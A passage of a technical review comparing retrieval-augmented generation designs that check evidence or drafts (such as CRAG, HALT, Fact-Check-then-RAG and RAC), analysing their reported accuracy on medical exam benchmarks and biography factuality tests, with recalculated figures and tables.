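A system can also check the retrieved passages before it writes an answer. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design of this kind, called CRAG. A small model scores about ten passages for relevance to the question. If at least one scores above an upper threshold, the system splits the passages into strips of a few sentences and drops the irrelevant strips. If all of them score below a lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web with keywords taken from the question. Otherwise, it combines the filtered passages with web results.

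Because the second query is written before any draft exists, it can't repeat a draft's mistake, but it also can't include a drug name that only a draft would have supplied.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system from free components. On 1,385 questions about obscure subjects, the rebuilt system answered 54.4 per cent correctly, against 51.4 per cent for question-driven retrieval. It made no second search, so the gain must have come from selecting text. Adding a Wikipedia search for the in-between cases lowered overall accuracy to 53.2 per cent. Part of the gain may reflect having more text to select from, because the comparison system received only the top passage. The figures come from single runs, so a difference of a point means little.

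The grader appeared to work mostly by matching names. Yalavarthi examined nine cases in detail and found that a shared name raised the relevance score and a missing one lowered it. On school science questions, which seldom name a person, the grader put 88 per cent of cases in the in-between category. Patient vignettes seldom name a person either, so a medical system would probably need a grader trained on medical questions.

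*VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical question-answering system built for a shared task at the BioNLP 2025 workshop. Its verifier, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, reads the passages retrieved with the question and keeps the relevant ones. If these aren't enough for an answer, it writes a new query for the missing evidence, for up to three rounds. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, then drafts the answer. The verifier checks the draft's claims, and the second model revises the unsupported ones using the passages it already has, without another search.

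On short-answer questions, the score for coverage of the reference answer rose from 0.168 for the 7-billion-parameter model alone to 0.269 with the full system. On questions that asked why a given answer was wrong, it rose from 0.358 to 0.559, slightly above a specialised medical model with 32 billion parameters. The organisers allowed only three entries, so Phasook and colleagues couldn't submit a version with retrieval but no verifier. The results therefore don't show whether the verifier improved on retrieval alone.

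### Search agents that check their evidence

In most later designs, the model acts as a search agent that writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to write another. Search-R1 and ReSearch, both from 2025, use reinforcement learning to teach the model how to search, adjusting it according to how well its attempts turn out. This feedback is more direct than Self-RAG's copied labels, but *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) cites analyses in which agents trained this way still often searched too much or too little.

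HALT adds a separate check to an existing agent. Before the search begins, a model lists the claims that the evidence must cover. For the question about the founder of Versus, one claim would concern who founded Versus and another how that person died. After each search, a small verifier compares the new sentences with every claim and labels each pair a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops when every claim has a match.

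Roh and Han tested this on three sets of questions that require several facts. An agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model used all eight of its allowed searches on 78 to 88 per cent of questions. HALT cut its searches by 17, 18 and 2 per cent on the three sets without a meaningful loss of accuracy. With claims taken from the tests' own annotations, HALT could cut searches by 20 to 45 per cent, although on one test they could not rule out an accuracy loss of more than two points. The difference shows how much the savings depend on guessing the right claims in advance.

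An agent with 7 billion parameters had the opposite problem and often stopped too early. Roh and Han made it continue whenever a claim still lacked evidence, which raised accuracy by 7, 3 and 4 points on the three tests. This resembles targeted retrieval because an unsupported claim triggers another search. On one of the tests, accuracy rose by 26 points on questions where the extra searches covered every claim, and by 3 points on the rest. The extra searches may not account for the whole difference, since questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer.

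These tests used small document pools that always contained the answer. When Roh and Han let the smaller agent search all of Wikipedia, HALT found complete evidence for 6 per cent of the questions on one test, down from 68 per cent. Current large models may also stop at better moments than the small ones tested.

In *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems run by agents, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe seven design patterns, one of which is to draft an answer, extract its claims, search for evidence on each, and revise with citations. They consider this pattern suited to medicine and law, where readers need to trace the evidence, but warn that a system may attach irrelevant evidence to a claim just to supply a citation. One of their examples is Chain-of-Verification, although it retrieves nothing. Search-R2 fits the pattern better. They describe it as an agent with a built-in refiner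 that repairs faulty reasoning through further retrieval.

| Design | What sets off a search | Query | Use of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | A finished text | Questions about each part | Edit what they contradict |
| CRITIC | A finished answer | Queries to test the answer | Write a critique and a new answer |
| Chain-of-Verification | Nothing (no search) | None | None |
| FLARE | A low-probability word | The next sentence, without doubtful words or as a question | Rewrite that sentence |
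| Self-RAG | A learned marker | The question and preceding text | Write one candidate per passage |
| EVER | Each new sentence | Yes/no questions about its details | Correct or rewrite the sentence |
| CRAG | The question, then poor passages | The question, then keywords from it | Filter, then answer |
| VeReaFine | The question, then missing evidence | The question, then a query for the gap | Filter, answer, revise |
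| HALT | A claim without evidence | The agent's next query | Answer when every claim has a match |
| Fact-Check-then-RAG | A finished draft | The question and each claim | Regenerate with documents for failed claims |

### The case for each trigger

Searching before writing keeps the model's mistakes out of the query. The peach example shows what can happen when they get in, and FLARE's two-point gain from deleting doubtful words suggests that the effect is real but modest. The model also reads the evidence before committing to an answer. However, this design retrieves documents for every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without them, as with the sinking pear.

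Searching during writing matters most when later steps depend on earlier ones. If a medical answer begins with the wrong diagnosis, everything it says about treatment may be useless, and correcting the diagnosis before the system writes further prevents this. The benefit should be smaller for short answers, where errors have little room to spread. A system that works sentence by sentence has less context for its queries than one that waits for a complete draft.

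The main argument for waiting until a check fails is that the system then has the question, the model's reasoning, its conclusion and a list of the unsupported claims, so it can search for what is missing. HALT's experiment with the agent that stopped too early suggests that this information is valuable. But a wrong draft can mislead the search, and a mistaken check can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as happened in CRITIC. Fact-Check-then-RAG reduces the second risk by hiding the draft and the verdict from the answering model.

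The biography results from Kang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between searching first and checking each sentence against search results. With the smaller Llama 2 model, the FActScore was 79.4 for searching first, 76.9 for checking, and 86.4 for both. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 92.7, 94.5 and 95.8. Neither method was clearly better, and combining them helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one. The task favours searching first because a biography request, unlike many patient vignettes, names what to look up.

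## Accuracy tests on medical exam and research questions

The main evidence for Fact-Check-then-RAG comes from Tran and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 70B Instruct on the five MIRAGE tests. The model answered every question three ways: from memory with step-by-step reasoning, with documents found by using the question as the search query (the standard MedRAG setup), and with one round of Fact-Check-then-RAG. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

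| Test | No retrieval | Question-driven retrieval | Fact-Check-then-RAG | Margin over question-driven retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 73.53 | 68.58 | 77.52 | 8.94 |
| MMLU-Medical | 85.12 | 82.46 | 86.78 | 4.32 |
| PubMedQA | 60.60 | 70.80 | 73.60 | 2.80 |
| BioASQ | 80.58 | 87.70 | 87.86 | 0.16 |
| MedMCQA | 71.21 | 68.78 | 72.77 | 3.99 |
| Average | 74.21 | 75.66 | 79.71 | 4.05 |

Fact-Check-then-RAG scored highest on every test. The paper's text gives its gain over no retrieval on MedQA as 4.99 per cent, but the scores in the paper's table, 77.52 and 73.53, differ by 3.99 points. The stated gains on the other tests match the table.

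The averages give each test equal weight, although the tests differ greatly in size. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) lists 4,183 questions for MedMCQA and only 500 for PubMedQA. If all 7,663 questions are pooled, the model answers about 73.7 per cent correctly with no retrieval, 72.3 per cent with question-driven retrieval and 76.8 per cent with Fact-Check-then-RAG. Question-driven retrieval then does slightly worse than no retrieval, and the gain from Fact-Check-then-RAG over no retrieval falls from 5.5 points to about 3.

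### Why the margin varies

On the three exam tests, question-driven retrieval lowered accuracy compared with no retrieval, by 4.95 points on MedQA, 2.66 on MMLU-Medical and 2.43 on MedMCQA. These losses account for more than half of Fact-Check-then-RAG's lead over question-driven retrieval on each test, including 4.95 of the 8.94 points on MedQA.

Tran and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages caused the losses. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found similar losses in newer models. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, they tested nine models on 2,374 medical questions, and searching by question lowered the accuracy of six.

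The results are different on the two research tests, where searching with the question raised accuracy by 10.20 points on PubMedQA and 7.12 on BioASQ. According to *MedCite* (2025), PubMedQA's questions are the titles of research articles or derive from them. The MedCorp collection includes PubMed, so searching with the question can directly find the article that answers it, which leaves little for a better query to improve.

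The 0.16-point margin on BioASQ is one question out of 618. On PubMedQA the margin is 14 questions out of 500, which could be chance. The margin on MedQA, 114 questions out of 1,273, is too large to be chance.

### How well the checker chose

Fact-Check-then-RAG can correct an answer only if the checker flags it. Tran and colleagues compared their checker, RAFE, with Factcheck-GPT, an earlier system that uses GPT-3.5 and Google searches. Precision is again the share of passed answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that pass. All figures are percentages.

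| Test | Llama's accuracy | Factcheck-GPT precision | Factcheck-GPT recall | RAFE precision | RAFE recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 73.53 | 77.35 | 29.91 | 86.52 | 75.43 |
| MMLU-Medical | 85.12 | 84.00 | 44.77 | 93.00 | 58.79 |
| PubMedQA | 60.60 | 50.93 | 63.37 | 72.76 | 69.64 |
| BioASQ | 80.58 | 85.29 | 29.12 | 96.27 | 51.81 |
| MedMCQA | 71.21 | 75.31 | 28.92 | 81.62 | 43.90 |

A checker that passed answers at random would have a precision equal to the model's overall accuracy. RAFE's precision is 8 to 16 points above that level on every test. Factcheck-GPT's is 4 or 5 points above it on three tests and below it on the other two. On PubMedQA, about half of the answers Factcheck-GPT passed were right, compared with 111 of the 123 it rejected.

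RAFE's advantage over Factcheck-GPT could come from several changes. Tran and colleagues' 2024 preprint describes replacing GPT-3.5 with Qwen2, adding the exam question to the checker's prompts, and searching a medical collection instead of the web. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The paper also reports an "alignment ratio", the share of answers on which the checker's verdict agrees with the answer key. The ratio is a poor guide to how well a checker works here, because one that passed every answer would match or beat RAFE. On MedQA, RAFE's ratio is 0.73, compared with 0.42 for Factcheck-GPT, but passing every answer would also score about 0.73 because Llama got 73.5 per cent of the questions right. On MMLU-Medical, BioASQ and MedMCQA, passing every answer would score well above RAFE.

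Because of its low recall, RAFE flagged 1,674 of the model's 2,984 correct answers on MedMCQA, so the model had to reconsider more than half of them.

### How much the flagged answers improved

Tran and colleagues report accuracy for whole tests, but their counts also show roughly what happened to the flagged answers. Let f be the share of answers that the checker flags, a₀ the accuracy of those answers before regeneration, and a₁ their accuracy afterwards. Passed answers stay as they are, so they cancel out of the comparison:

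gain = f × (a₁ − a₀)

On MedQA, Llama answered 936 of the 1,273 questions correctly. RAFE flagged 457 answers, of which 230 were correct, so f is 0.359 and a₀ is 50.3 per cent. The overall gain was 3.99 points, which gives:

a₁ = 50.3 + 3.99 / 0.359 ≈ 61.4 per cent

Regeneration therefore raised accuracy on the flagged questions from about 50 to about 61 per cent, a net gain of 51 correct answers. Even perfect regeneration would have raised accuracy on the whole test to only 91.4 per cent, because RAFE had left 110 wrong answers unflagged.

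The next table repeats the calculation for all five tests. The numbers of flagged answers come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated here. The fifth column is the net gain in correct answers divided by the number of wrong answers that RAFE flagged.

| Test | Flagged | Correct before | Correct after | Net correction of flagged errors | Whole test with perfect regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
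| MedQA | 457 of 1,273 (36%) | 50% | 61% | 22% | 91% |
| MMLU-Medical | 503 of 1,089 (46%) | 76% | 80% | 15% | 96% |
| PubMedQA | 210 of 500 (42%) | 44% | 75% | 55% | 84% |
| BioASQ | 350 of 618 (57%) | 69% | 81% | 41% | 98% |
| MedMCQA | 2,578 of 4,183 (62%) | 65% | 67% | 7% | 93% |

The MedMCQA row is slightly less certain than the others because Llama's original accuracy is 71.34 per cent when calculated from the paper's counts but 71.21 per cent in its accuracy table. The difference does not affect the rounded figures.

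Regeneration worked best on the two research tests, where searching with the question also helped. This suggests much of the gain there came from having the right article in the collection, regardless of which query found it. On MedMCQA, the system regenerated 62 per cent of its answers but corrected only a net 7 per cent of the errors among them.

On every test except PubMedQA, failed regeneration reduced accuracy more than the errors the checker missed. On MedQA, RAFE's checker missed 110 errors, and another 176 questions were flagged but still had wrong answers after regeneration. A stricter checker would not help with those 176, since they were already flagged.

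All these gains are net figures, so on MedQA the model may have corrected 51 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 120 and spoiled 69. Huang warns that equal net gains can hide such differences, and recommends reporting a repair rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and a harm rate (the share of right answers that become wrong). A high harm rate calls for a checker with fewer false alarms, while a low repair rate suggests a problem with the documents or with how the model reads them.

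### What the comparison leaves open

Besides using different queries from question-driven retrieval, Fact-Check-then-RAG adds documents only when a draft fails the check, gives the model a second attempt, involves a second model, and runs many more searches. The published comparison changes all of these at once, so it can't show which of them raised accuracy. Each of the following runs would isolate one of them.

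| Missing run | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Regenerate only the flagged answers, using documents found with the question | The query |
| Regenerate only the flagged answers, without documents | The second attempt |
| Regenerate every answer, using documents found for its claims | The gate |
| Have Llama check its own drafts | The second model |
| Give question-driven retrieval as many searches and passages | The search budget |

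The run with question-retrieved documents matters most for testing targeted retrieval, because it would keep RAFE's choice of answers and change only the source of the passages. If it also scored about 77.5 per cent on MedQA, searching with failed claims would have added nothing, and an operator could use the simpler query.

The published totals put rough limits on the gate's contribution. Fact-Check-then-RAG got 114 more MedQA questions right than question-driven retrieval did. If question-retrieved documents made no net difference to the flagged answers, the gate would account for 63 of the 114, by keeping distracting passages away from good answers. The gate could account for all 114 only if question-driven retrieval matched Fact-Check-then-RAG on the flagged questions and reduced accuracy on the passed ones from 87 to 73 per cent. That is a large drop, so the gate probably explains much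 of the margin but not all.

A second attempt can raise accuracy without any new information. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and the checker flags a quarter of the right answers and two thirds of the wrong ones, which is close to RAFE's rates on MedQA. It will flag 15 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so only 36 per cent of the flagged answers are right. If the model tries those 42 questions again without retrieving any documents, it will get about 60 per cent of them right, a gain of 24 points.

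This happens because the checker selects drafts in which the model happened to answer wrongly. A real model gives the same answer to many questions every time, so the effect should be much smaller in practice. Still, it could account for part of the 11-point rise on MedQA, and only a run without documents would show how much. Huang argues more generally that studies should distinguish the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of adding a new source.

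RAFE also lets Qwen2 judge from its own medical knowledge, so a flag may mean little more than that Qwen2 disagrees with Llama. Disagreement between two models makes it more likely that a question is hard, but an operator could detect it by asking both models, without any search. The LEAF table doesn't include Qwen2's own scores on the five tests. If Qwen2 alone scored 77 per cent on MedQA, the system would only match its checker while using more computation.

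RAFE also searches more, running 15 searches for a five-statement draft where question-driven retrieval normally runs one. Even searching with 15 random rewordings of the question might find a useful passage that a single search missed.

In a November 2026 review, Huang wrote that comparisons between systems that decide when to search should use the same document collection, score the evidence found separately from the answers, and count both searches and model calls. Without separate scores, a gain from finding a missing passage looks the same as a gain from making better use of a passage that both systems had. Tran and colleagues used MedRAG's documents for both methods and counted model calls, but they didn't count searches or measure how often either method found the decisive evidence.

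### Searching with a draft but no gate

No published study appears to have repeated the LEAF comparison with newer models or added the missing runs. Kim and colleagues ran the closest test of the query. They had each model answer the question without documents, then used that answer, including its reasoning, as the search query instead of the question. A small model trained on medical experts' judgements removed passages it classified as irrelevant, and the answering model received the question and the remaining passages. They did not check the draft answers, so every question went through retrieval.

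The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the same model without retrieval. Each is an average over MedQA, MedMCQA, part of MMLU and two harder tests.

| Model | Search with the question | Search with the draft, plus filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Searching with the draft beat searching with the question for all nine models in the study, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. This supports the idea that a draft contains useful search terms, although part of the gain came from the filter. Kim and colleagues tested the draft search and the filter separately on the Llama models, and both helped.

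For Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model in the LEAF study, the new query and the filter together added 1.9 points over search by question, whereas Fact-Check-then-RAG's margin on the three exam tests averages 5.7 points. The comparison is rough because the tests and retrievers differ, but it fits the view that the gate or the second attempt contributed a good deal to the LEAF result.

A draft can also misdirect the search, as Kim and colleagues found in a child's case. The model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus B19 infection, so the search returned passages on that disease and none on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. A checker might have caught the error, but only if it had searched beyond parvovirus.

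Retrieval helped stronger models less. Even with the draft as the query and the filter in place, it slightly lowered the average accuracy of the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what standard medical collections contain, so extra passages add little and can still distract them. They also tested models on 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA journals, where searching with the question lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5 points. The improved method reduced that loss to 1 point.

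### Searching again when support is missing

*Self-MedRAG* (Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses unsupported claims to trigger retrieval. The system first searches with the question, and a DeepSeek model writes an answer with a rationale. A checker then compares each statement in the rationale with the retrieved passages. If fewer than 70 per cent of the statements have support, the system adds the unsupported ones to the query, searches again and writes a new answer. Unlike Fact-Check-then-RAG, it shows the model its earlier answer and reasoning.

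On a sample of 1,000 questions from two tests, accuracy rose from 80.0 per cent with a single search to 83.3 per cent with the loop on MedQA, and from 69.1 to 79.8 per cent on PubMedQA. The checker was RoBERTa-large-MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Replacing it with Llama 3.1 8B lowered both scores by about a point or less, so this kind of loop doesn't seem to need a large checker.

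The results are in the same direction as LEAF's, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The 3-point gain on MedQA and the larger gain on PubMedQA both combine the effects of a new query, more passages and another attempt. Ryan and colleagues didn't test a version that searched again with the original question. They also took their PubMedQA questions from the artificially labeled part of the dataset and removed every question whose answer was "maybe".

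Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. The system scored 42 or 43 per cent on MedQA with either retriever alone, but 80 per cent with the two result lists merged. Merging is unlikely to help that much, so something may have gone wrong in the single-retriever runs. A chart of the successive rounds also shows MedQA accuracy of 86.1 per cent after the second round, well above the 83.3 per cent in the main results.

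*SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) uses the same five tests as LEAF, but its trigger is a gap in the evidence rather than a failed claim, because the system never drafts an answer before searching. It first turns the question into a short list of the task, the medical terms and the patient's circumstances, and searches with that list. The model then judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model describes the gap and writes up to three more queries. A final step sorts the evidence into a report and picks an answer.

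The table shows average accuracy over the five tests. i-MedRAG, one of the comparison systems, generates follow-up queries for a fixed number of rounds without checking whether the evidence is sufficient.

| Model | No retrieval | MedRAG | i-MedRAG | SEMA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 79.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
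| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| GLM-4.0-Flash | 53.1 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 63.8 |

i-MedRAG searches more than MedRAG but did no better on average, which suggests that extra searches alone don't explain gains of this size. What the system searches for seems to matter more. The comparison with SEMA-RAG isn't clean, however, because SEMA-RAG also interprets the question first and writes a report at the end.

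Huang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time with DeepSeek-V3.1. Removing the follow-up searches reduced accuracy the most, from 90.0 to 83.6 per cent on MedQA and from 59.2 to 50.8 per cent on PubMedQA. The searches may have helped through better-aimed queries, more evidence, or both. Each query returns 16 passages, so the full system could collect up to 64 and the reduced one only 16. The benefit levelled off after two or three rounds, and further searching could bring in noise.

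The Gemini row is weaker evidence than the others. Without retrieval, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 41 per cent on MedMCQA, far below the 71 per cent of the older Llama 3 70B. A problem with the prompt or with extracting answers from the model's replies could explain this low score, and any method that avoided the problem would then seem to improve accuracy more than it really did.

These runs also show how much the collection matters. Huang and colleagues searched only textbooks and StatPearls, and their best PubMedQA score was 59.2 per cent. Llama 3 70B reached 70.8 per cent in the LEAF study with an ordinary search by question. Huang and colleagues used newer models and a more elaborate search, but these couldn't make up for the missing PubMed abstracts.

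*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), which covers four of the five tests, reports a smaller difference. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 72.8 per cent without retrieval, 76.1 with one round of search and 78.6 with repeated rounds. The figures come from a single run, and the repeated rounds again had a larger search budget.

### Law, finance and science

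Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine. Tran and colleagues list the focus on medicine as a limitation, although they expect the method to work in other fields. No comparable accuracy test seems to exist for law, finance or the natural sciences.

Other papers recommend similar methods for these fields without testing them there. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a checker for biomedical claims and states that the approach should transfer to legal and financial questions. Mishra and colleagues suggest checking drafts by retrieval for legal and compliance work, but note that the method cannot correct a claim when the collection lacks the relevant fact. The PubMedQA results show how much a missing fact can matter, so a medical result is weak evidence of how the method would perform at a law firm, whose collection may lack the deciding judgment.

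### Where current models stand

Models have improved on these tests by far more than Fact-Check-then-RAG raised Llama 3's scores. *ClinFusion* (2026) lists scores for three models since replaced by newer ones. The table shows these scores alongside the LEAF results, in percentages.

| Test | Llama 3 70B, no retrieval | Llama 3 70B, Fact-Check-then-RAG | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
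|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 73.5 | 77.5 | 91.0 | 95.1 | 90.4 |
| MMLU-Medical | 85.1 | 86.8 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| MedMCQA | 71.2 | 72.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 | 78.8 |

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026. The best scores were 94.7 per cent on MedQA and 83.8 per cent on a 1,000-question sample of MedMCQA. The MedQA score is higher than the 91.4 per cent Llama 3 would have reached if it had corrected every answer RAFE flagged.

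Their best PubMedQA score, 81.6 per cent, isn't comparable with the LEAF figures because their models received the article's abstract with the question. On BioASQ without supplied documents, Huang and colleagues report a top score of 88.7 per cent, from Kimi K2 with SEMA-RAG. That is less than a percentage point above Llama 3 with Fact-Check-then-RAG, although the two systems searched different collections.

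*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes scores on MedQA and PubMedQA as near their ceiling and no longer useful for distinguishing leading models. Scores have more room to improve on harder tests. The three models in the table scored between 37 and 65 per cent on MedXpertQA, which has ten-option questions at the level of specialist board exams.

A gate is harder to benefit from when the model is already accurate. A model that gets 95 per cent of MedQA right answers 1,209 questions correctly and 64 incorrectly. If RAFE made errors at the same rates as it did with Llama 3, it would flag about 297 of the right answers and 43 of the wrong ones. If regeneration then made one in ten of the flagged right answers wrong, it would have to correct about 70 per cent of the flagged wrong ones to keep accuracy the same. With Llama 3, RAFE flagged almost equal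 numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model only needed to correct errors at a slightly higher rate than it made new ones. A current system would need a checker that flags far fewer right answers.

Small models that a hospital can run on its own computers may still benefit. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the smaller model from each developer scored an average of 8.7 points lower than the larger one. Kim and colleagues found their largest gain with Llama 3.1 8B. But replacing an old model with a newer one of similar size may be easier than building a checker around the old one. MedGemma 27B, a medical model with fewer than half the parameters of Llama 3 70B, averaged 84.7 per cent on the September tests without retrieval.

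Models may score high on exams partly because they have memorized the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question, which the strongest model did about a quarter of the time. Accuracy stayed high on questions the models could not reconstruct, so memorization doesn't seem to explain most of their performance.

The answer options made a much larger difference. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. Fact-Check-then-RAG gives the options to both the answering model and the checker, and in the bladder-cancer case the checker rejected the draft partly by comparing the options. Doctors' questions rarely come with five options, so answering and checking would both be harder in practice, though retrieval would also have many more errors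 to correct.

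## Factuality tests on longer answers

A biography or an explanation isn't multiple-choice and may contain dozens of claims, so tests of longer answers usually score the share of claims that a source supports. Question-driven retrieval does much better on these tests than on medical exams. The strongest result in its favour is from *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025), where one search before writing raised GPT-3.5's score on biographies by 14.5 points. Most methods of correcting the draft afterwards added little to the score or lowered it.

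### One search, then a check

RAC stands for Retrieval Augmented Correction. The system searches once, using the task itself as the query, and relies on the same documents at every later step:

1. The model writes an answer with the documents in its prompt.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts.
3. It compares each fact with the documents and labels it True, False or Not Mentioned.
4. It corrects the False facts and leaves the others alone.
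5. It revises the answer to match the resulting list.

A fact is False if the documents contain a similar statement with a different meaning, and Not Mentioned if they contain no similar statement. Fact-Check-then-RAG puts both kinds under one label. Li and Flanigan keep the Not Mentioned facts because deleting them gave worse results in early experiments, though they don't publish those figures. Keeping them makes sense for a system that searches only once. A single Wikipedia article leaves out many true facts about a person, so a missing claim is only weak evidence of an error. However, an invented detail stays in the answer if no document contradicts it.

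### The biography scores

The table gives FActScores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. In the "from memory" columns, the model receives no documents until it has finished its draft. The GPT-3.5 scores appeared in Li and Flanigan's 2024 preprint, and the published version added the GPT-4o scores and margins of error.

| Method | GPT-3.5, draft from memory | GPT-3.5, draft with documents | GPT-4o, draft from memory | GPT-4o, draft with documents |
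|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 78.9 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| With RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| With CRITIC | 85.2 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| With EVER | 93.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| With RAC | 88.2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 |

Adding RARR, which normally searches with questions about each part of a text, lowered the score of GPT-3.5's document-based drafts from 93.4 to 85.5. CRITIC lowered it to 92.0 and RAC raised it to 93.7. Most of these scores have margins of error just under one point, so the changes from CRITIC and RAC could be noise, but the drop from RARR is too large to be noise.

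That loss may not be evidence against searching claim by claim. According to a note under the results, Li and Flanigan reran the older methods with the documents that RAC had retrieved, though they describe the set-up less definitely elsewhere, as using the same search engine "or" the same documents. If RARR ran no searches of its own, its low score reflects only how GPT-3.5 edited the text. The loss also nearly vanished with GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-3.5's weak editing was at least part of the problem.

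EVER, which checks one sentence at a time, raised GPT-4o's score from 92.7 to 96.5, a gain much larger than the margins of error. This suggests that checking a draft can help even after a good search.

The table's cleanest comparison is between reading the documents before writing and using them afterwards to correct a draft. With GPT-3.5, reading first scored 93.4 and correcting with RAC scored 88.2. Li and Flanigan repeated this with the reference articles FActScore uses to check answers. Reading first rose to 97.6, but correction reached only 88.4, so the correction step, not the search, was the limit. With GPT-4o, using RAC to correct a draft written from memory scored higher (94.7) than reading first (92.7), so the advantage of reading first may not extend to stronger models.

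FActScore also does not measure what a correction removes. In the paper's example, a draft about the actress Sara Paxton gave a birth date and birthplace, and the checker labelled that statement False. The revised biography keeps the birthplace but gives no birth date. It also names only three of the draft's six films, because the list of atomic facts had left out the other three.

### Why correcting every claim did harm

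Li and Flanigan also tried skipping the labels and sending every claim to the correction step. Whether this helps depends on how many claims are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the step fixes half of the wrong claims and introduces errors into 4 per cent of the right ones. If 50 of 100 claims are right, it fixes 25 and spoils two. If 93 are right, it fixes three or four and spoils about as many.

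The results follow this pattern. The table shows what happened when each model checked and corrected its own biographies.

| Model and draft | Draft alone | Correct every claim | Correct only False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with documents | 93.4 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, with documents | 90.2 | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| GPT-3.5, from memory | 78.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, from memory | 48.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 |

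Correcting everything seriously harmed only Llama 2's document-based drafts. When Llama 2 wrote from memory, checking first removed nearly all the benefit of correction, presumably because such a small model seldom detected its own errors. The score rose to 70.1 when GPT-3.5 checked and corrected Llama 2's drafts instead. Checking therefore protects good drafts, but a weak checker can also prevent bad ones from being repaired.

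The Paxton example shows one way that correction creates errors. Llama 2's draft from memory had credited her with an album and several screen roles that were not in the article. GPT-3.5, told to correct each claim from that article, wrote that she did not release the album and has not appeared in the series *Houdini & Doyle*. These denials may be true, but the same step would deny a real role that the article omitted. RAC's Not Mentioned label avoids turning missing information into denials.

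### TruthfulQA and LongFact

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Flanigan compared each answer with lists of correct and incorrect answers, using several automatic measures of similarity. On BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-3.5 scored 58.3 per cent without documents and 67.2 per cent with them. Adding RAC to the version with documents raised the score to 70.4, while RARR lowered it to 63.3, CRITIC to 61.8 and EVER to 55.7. EVER was the worst method here, although it did as well as any on biographies. GPT-4o scored 69.9 without documents, 77.8 with them and 79.1 with RAC added, but the last gain is within the margins of error. The preprint described RAC as better than all earlier methods on this test, which the published version softened to "similarly or better".

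Two features of the test make these gains hard to interpret. Google returned pages containing the test's own answers, and although Li and Flanigan removed results from sites such as GitHub and Kaggle, copies elsewhere could have remained. According to the preprint, the model could also reply "I have no comment" if the documents contained no answer, and TruthfulQA treats such replies as truthful. Some of the improvement may therefore come from declining more often. Scores on a measure of word overlap also suggest this, because better knowledge can hardly explain why, with drafts from memory, Llama 2 7B with RAC reached 84.5 per cent and GPT-4o with RAC only 60.3 per cent.

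One of the two authors also read 100 of GPT-4o's final answers without knowing how they had been scored. Ninety had no fault at any stage. Retrieving the wrong documents caused four of the ten errors, more than any other step, and the correction and revision steps introduced only one.

LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed accounts of a specific concept or object, adds little evidence. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o scored 71.9 without documents, 82.9 with documents, and 83.0 with both documents and RAC, but the margins of error ranged from about 7 to 12 points.

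### How much the question reveals

These results seem to conflict with those from the medical exams, where searching with the question often lowered accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a biography request names what to look up, while a patient vignette often doesn't. For example, "Tell me a bio of Kang Ji-hwan" contains the title of the article that answers it. For such requests, Li and Flanigan searched Google for the person's name and the word "Wikipedia", removed results that didn't contain the name, and kept the first Wikipedia page. A draft was unlikely to improve that query. In the bladder-cancer case, by contrast, the drug's name came only from the draft.

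The existing data only partly support this hypothesis. In the LEAF experiments by Tran and colleagues, searching with the question improved accuracy on the two research tests and lowered it most on MedQA, which has many vignettes. The MedMCQA results fit less well, because searching with the question also lowered accuracy there, even though its questions are mostly short and often name their subject.

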